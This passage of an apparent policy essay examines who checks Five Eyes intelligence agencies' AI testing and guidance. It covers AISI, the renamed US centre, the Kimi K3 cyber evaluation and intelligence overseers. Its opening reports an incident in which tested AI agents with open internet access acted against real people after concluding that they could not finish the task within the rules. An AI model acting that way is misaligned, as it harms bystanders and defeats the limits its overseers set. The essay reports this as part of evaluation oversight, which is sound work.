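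AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), on the July tests in which agents acted against real people, admits several mistakes. AISI had given the agents open internet access without watching them work, and was too slow to reconsider this as models improved. Faulty instructions in some runs led an agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI said it planned to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review the incident. A classified benchmark could easily contain faulty instructions too, but other testers would not hear about them.

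Publishing is a limited check because AISI decides what to release and depends on companies' goodwill for early access. It is willing to say unwelcome things about AI. On 30 November its directors released the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations". Contradicting GCHQ would be a harder test of AISI's independence, and there is no obvious public example of it doing so.

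### The American centre since June

Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that US officials had told CAISI to take down an announcement of new testing agreements while the White House worked on Executive Order 14409, which then gave CAISI no role. CAISI's publications were reportedly halted within days of the order.

The halt did not last, at least for Chinese models. On 23 July CAISI and AISI published a joint test of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. The test again used The Last Ones, along with ExploitBench, a public Carnegie Mellon University benchmark based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The table combines figures from NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

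| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | Not given | 6 and 7 for the best two |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Not given in the text |
| ExploitBench flaws used to run an attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |

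Readers can use these details to judge which differences between models could be due to chance. Kimi K3 completed the attack once and Mythos Preview three times, which doesn't clearly show that Kimi K3 was worse. If two equally good models made ten attempts each, with a 20% chance of finishing each attempt, their totals would differ by two or more about 39% of the time. The gap between Kimi K3 and the best models of July is much harder to attribute to chance.

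The testers also disclosed that they had switched off the US models' safeguards, the filters that block dangerous requests. The table therefore compares the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public can get them to do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the ExploitBench test, because the benchmark is public and Moonshot planned to release the model for download.

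NIST lists three assessments of individual models since June, all of Chinese models. The Kimi K3 assessment includes American models only for comparison. The work on Chinese models that Senator Budd praised has therefore continued, but it provides no check on NSA's rulings about American models.

The centre's official duties make this selective publication less surprising. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as the centre is now called, it leads unclassified evaluations, works with the intelligence agencies on others, and has to help secure American "dominance" of international standards. A foreign government might reasonably ask whether an organisation with that last task would publicise a serious weakness in an American model.

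Partners may publish some results on American models. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark it developed with the centre on a subject the government chose. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were right about half the time, and the best scored 67%. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that models mostly answered even when they recognised a question as risky. The work is useful, but Scale is not a disinterested tester. It sells evaluation services, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of the company in 2025.

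NIST has meanwhile shown that a test can keep its data secret and still be open about its methods. In July another of its divisions launched Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform on which NIST (2026) runs volunteers' models on data that the models' developers have never seen. NIST hides the data so that nobody can train a model on them, but it publishes the tasks and uses the same measures and scoring for everyone. AITE does not check NSA directly, since its first tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. But NSA could copy the arrangement by hiding its hacking tasks and publishing how it scores them.

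Canada and Australia also have civilian institutes, but neither yet rivals AISI as a source of published tests. Canada's, also called CAISI, opened in November 2024, largely to support research. Its budget of C$50 million over five years averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's annual budget. Australia announced its institute a year later and placed it in the industry department. In May 2026 it agreed with AISI to share research findings and work together on evaluation methods. A small institute then doesn't have to develop everything itself, but the two may miss the same problems.

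Even a well-funded civilian institute would catch only some kinds of problem. A public test could reveal that NSA had rated a harmless model as dangerous, or a dangerous one as harmless. But no test of a model would show that NSA knew of a better defence for AI agents and left it out of its advice. Finding that out would take someone with the right to read the agency's files.

### Who can read the files

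Each of the five countries has at least one body with that right.

| Overseer | Agency it covers | Main powers | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), Canada | CSE | Can see nearly all information except cabinet secrets | Has reviewed CSE's cyber operations; has begun a review of how security agencies use AI |
| Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, Australia | ASD | Can demand documents and testimony and enter premises | Can examine decisions to keep software flaws secret |
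| Intelligence and Security Committee, UK | GCHQ, including the NCSC | Members of Parliament examine policy, spending and some past operations | Criticised the cost of the NCSC's London office in 2020 |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner, UK | GCHQ | Judges review warrants; inspectors check how staff use surveillance powers | Oversees GCHQ's equities process |
| Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, New Zealand | GCSB | Investigates whether actions are lawful and proper | Found in 2024 that GCSB had hosted a foreign agency's spying system without telling ministers |
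| House and Senate intelligence committees, US | NSA | Hold hearings, receive secret briefings and draft intelligence laws | The Senate committee investigated DES in 1978 |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, US | NSA, among others | Reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy | Has reported on NSA's surveillance programmes |

None of them appears to have published a review of the agencies' advice on AI or of NSA's model tests. The closest precedent is the Senate committee's 1978 inquiry into DES. The committee had access to the files, but its public summary left out the fact the public most needed, that NSA had wanted a 48-bit key.

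The overseers have understandably concentrated mostly on spying. Intercepting someone's messages without authority is illegal, and an inspector can compare what an agency did with what its warrant allowed. An agency that leaves a paragraph out of a guide breaks no law and needs no warrant. When the British committee looked closely at the NCSC, it examined the NCSC's choice of an expensive building in central London. NSIRA's review of AI covers how security agencies use the technology, which may not include what they tell others to do.

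Some of these bodies are also short of staff or members. The Intelligence and Security Committee complained in 2025 that it had too few staff to do its job and that it relied on the Cabinet Office, part of which it oversees, to provide them. In the United States, President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025, leaving it without the quorum it needed to start new work. Even with all its members, the board could do little to oversee tests of hacking ability, because its remit is counterterrorism.

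Joint guidance creates a further gap, because each overseer can inspect only its own country's part in the May 2026 advice on AI agents. The overseers have compared methods through a council since 2016, but it cannot conduct joint investigations. If one agency asked to remove a sentence on limiting logs and the other five agreed, an inspector in Ottawa might see only the edited draft and not the reason for the change.

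Each overseer could still answer the main question by asking its own agency whether intelligence staff had commented on the draft and what had changed as a result, then publishing a one-page answer. The inquiry should be short because it would cover the drafting files for only one document. If all five countries reported that intelligence staff had not commented, that would increase trust in the guidance more than adding another signatory would.

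### Advice that other countries accept

Governments outside the alliance have been willing to sign its advice on AI. Chile, Israel, Japan, Nigeria, Poland and Singapore were among those that joined the 2023 guidelines. Germany, Israel, Japan, Norway, Singapore and Sweden joined Australia's guide for users of AI in January 2024, and Germany and the Netherlands joined the advice on industrial equipment in December 2025. They signed long after the Snowden disclosures, and the NSA's name was on each document.

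Only the Five Eyes agencies signed the May 2026 guidance on agents, but the lack of other signatures is weak evidence of growing distrust. The agencies leading a document decide whom to invite, and no government has publicly said that it refused to sign. The 2024 advice on deploying AI had no signatories outside the Five Eyes either, and Germany signed another document the following year.

Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, is a better guide because it has no intelligence mission and enough experts to disagree. It accepts some of the alliance's advice and also writes its own. In August 2025, nine months before the guidance on agents, the BSI and its French counterpart, ANSSI, published design principles for systems built on language models. They recommended isolating and monitoring each part of a system and limiting what it can access, and advised against letting such systems run without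 human oversight. Much of the later Five Eyes advice is similar, which is reassuring because neither the BSI nor ANSSI gains from making foreign systems easier to spy on.

The BSI and Italy's cyber agency also led a G7 project to list the components of AI systems. A software bill of materials lists a program's components so that users can quickly check whether any has been found unsafe. In 2025 the G7 group proposed that the list for AI should also cover models and training data. The United States, Britain and Canada took part as G7 members, but both lead agencies came from outside the Five Eyes. On post-quantum encryption, however, the BSI and ANSSI have recommended hybrids while NSA and the NCSC argue against them, so Germany evidently judges the alliance's advice case by case.

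The European Union has been similarly selective. Europeans have adopted British wording without giving the British or American government the power to decide whether a product is safe. European standards bodies did their own review of a text that began as the NCSC's guidelines, and approved it with almost no changes. But the European Commission asked two other organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act also allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the most capable models itself.

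### China's objections

China rejects the agencies' authority. In May 2023, when the Five Eyes agencies accused Chinese hackers of breaking into American infrastructure, a foreign ministry spokesperson called their report a "collective disinformation campaign" and described the NSA as the world's biggest hacking group. A Chinese industry association's report on US cyber operations that year covered the corruption of encryption standards. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed forming "exclusive groups".

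China is not a neutral critic. Its intelligence services hack foreign networks, and since 2021 it has required companies to report new flaws in their products to its industry ministry within two days, which creates much the same conflict between repairing flaws and exploiting them. That does not make its point about Dual_EC_DRBG wrong. China objects more to who writes the rules than to their content, and the AI safety framework it has published covers familiar risks such as poisoned data and the loss of human control.

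### Would anyone trust an NSA certificate?

Hickok predicted in June that hardly any foreign government would accept NSA as a certifier of AI. NSA has published no rulings on individual models and has not offered them to foreigners as certificates, so no government has yet had to decide, and the prediction can only be tested indirectly.

Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it seems. In April Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work and that Britain would cooperate on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She spoke five weeks before the executive order, so she can't have been reacting to NSA's new role. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI four weeks after the order, but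 governments have good reasons to build their own expertise whatever they think of NSA.

Better evidence is the ISO delegates' rejection of Simon and Speck, two ciphers that nobody had broken but that NSA would not fully explain.

Hickok does not discuss a certification scheme that provides evidence on the other side. More than 30 countries, including France, Germany, India and Japan, belong to an arrangement for recognising each other's security certificates for products such as firewalls. The arrangement uses published tests called the Common Criteria, and NSA manages the American part of it. Foreign governments have therefore accepted certificates from an NSA-run programme for many years, including after 2013.

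They could do so because commercial laboratories do the testing, the criteria are public, and a sceptical country can examine the product again. Since 2014, automatic recognition has also been largely limited to the less demanding levels of testing, and a member can make an exception for its own national security. As far as outsiders can tell, NSA's judgement of frontier models has none of these features. Hickok is probably right about a ruling that NSA issues without supporting evidence, but the record suggests that governments object more to having nothing they can check than to NSA's involvement.

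Britain's reaction to the encryption weaknesses fits this pattern. When the NCSC vouched for the discovery, it had a classified channel and its own cryptographers, two things most governments lack.

Those governments may also have little choice. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, foreign users lost access whether or not their governments agreed. Hickok expects such disruptions to lead other countries towards a wider range of suppliers. For now, a government that doubts NSA's judgement can test a model itself once it is available, but cannot make an American company release one.
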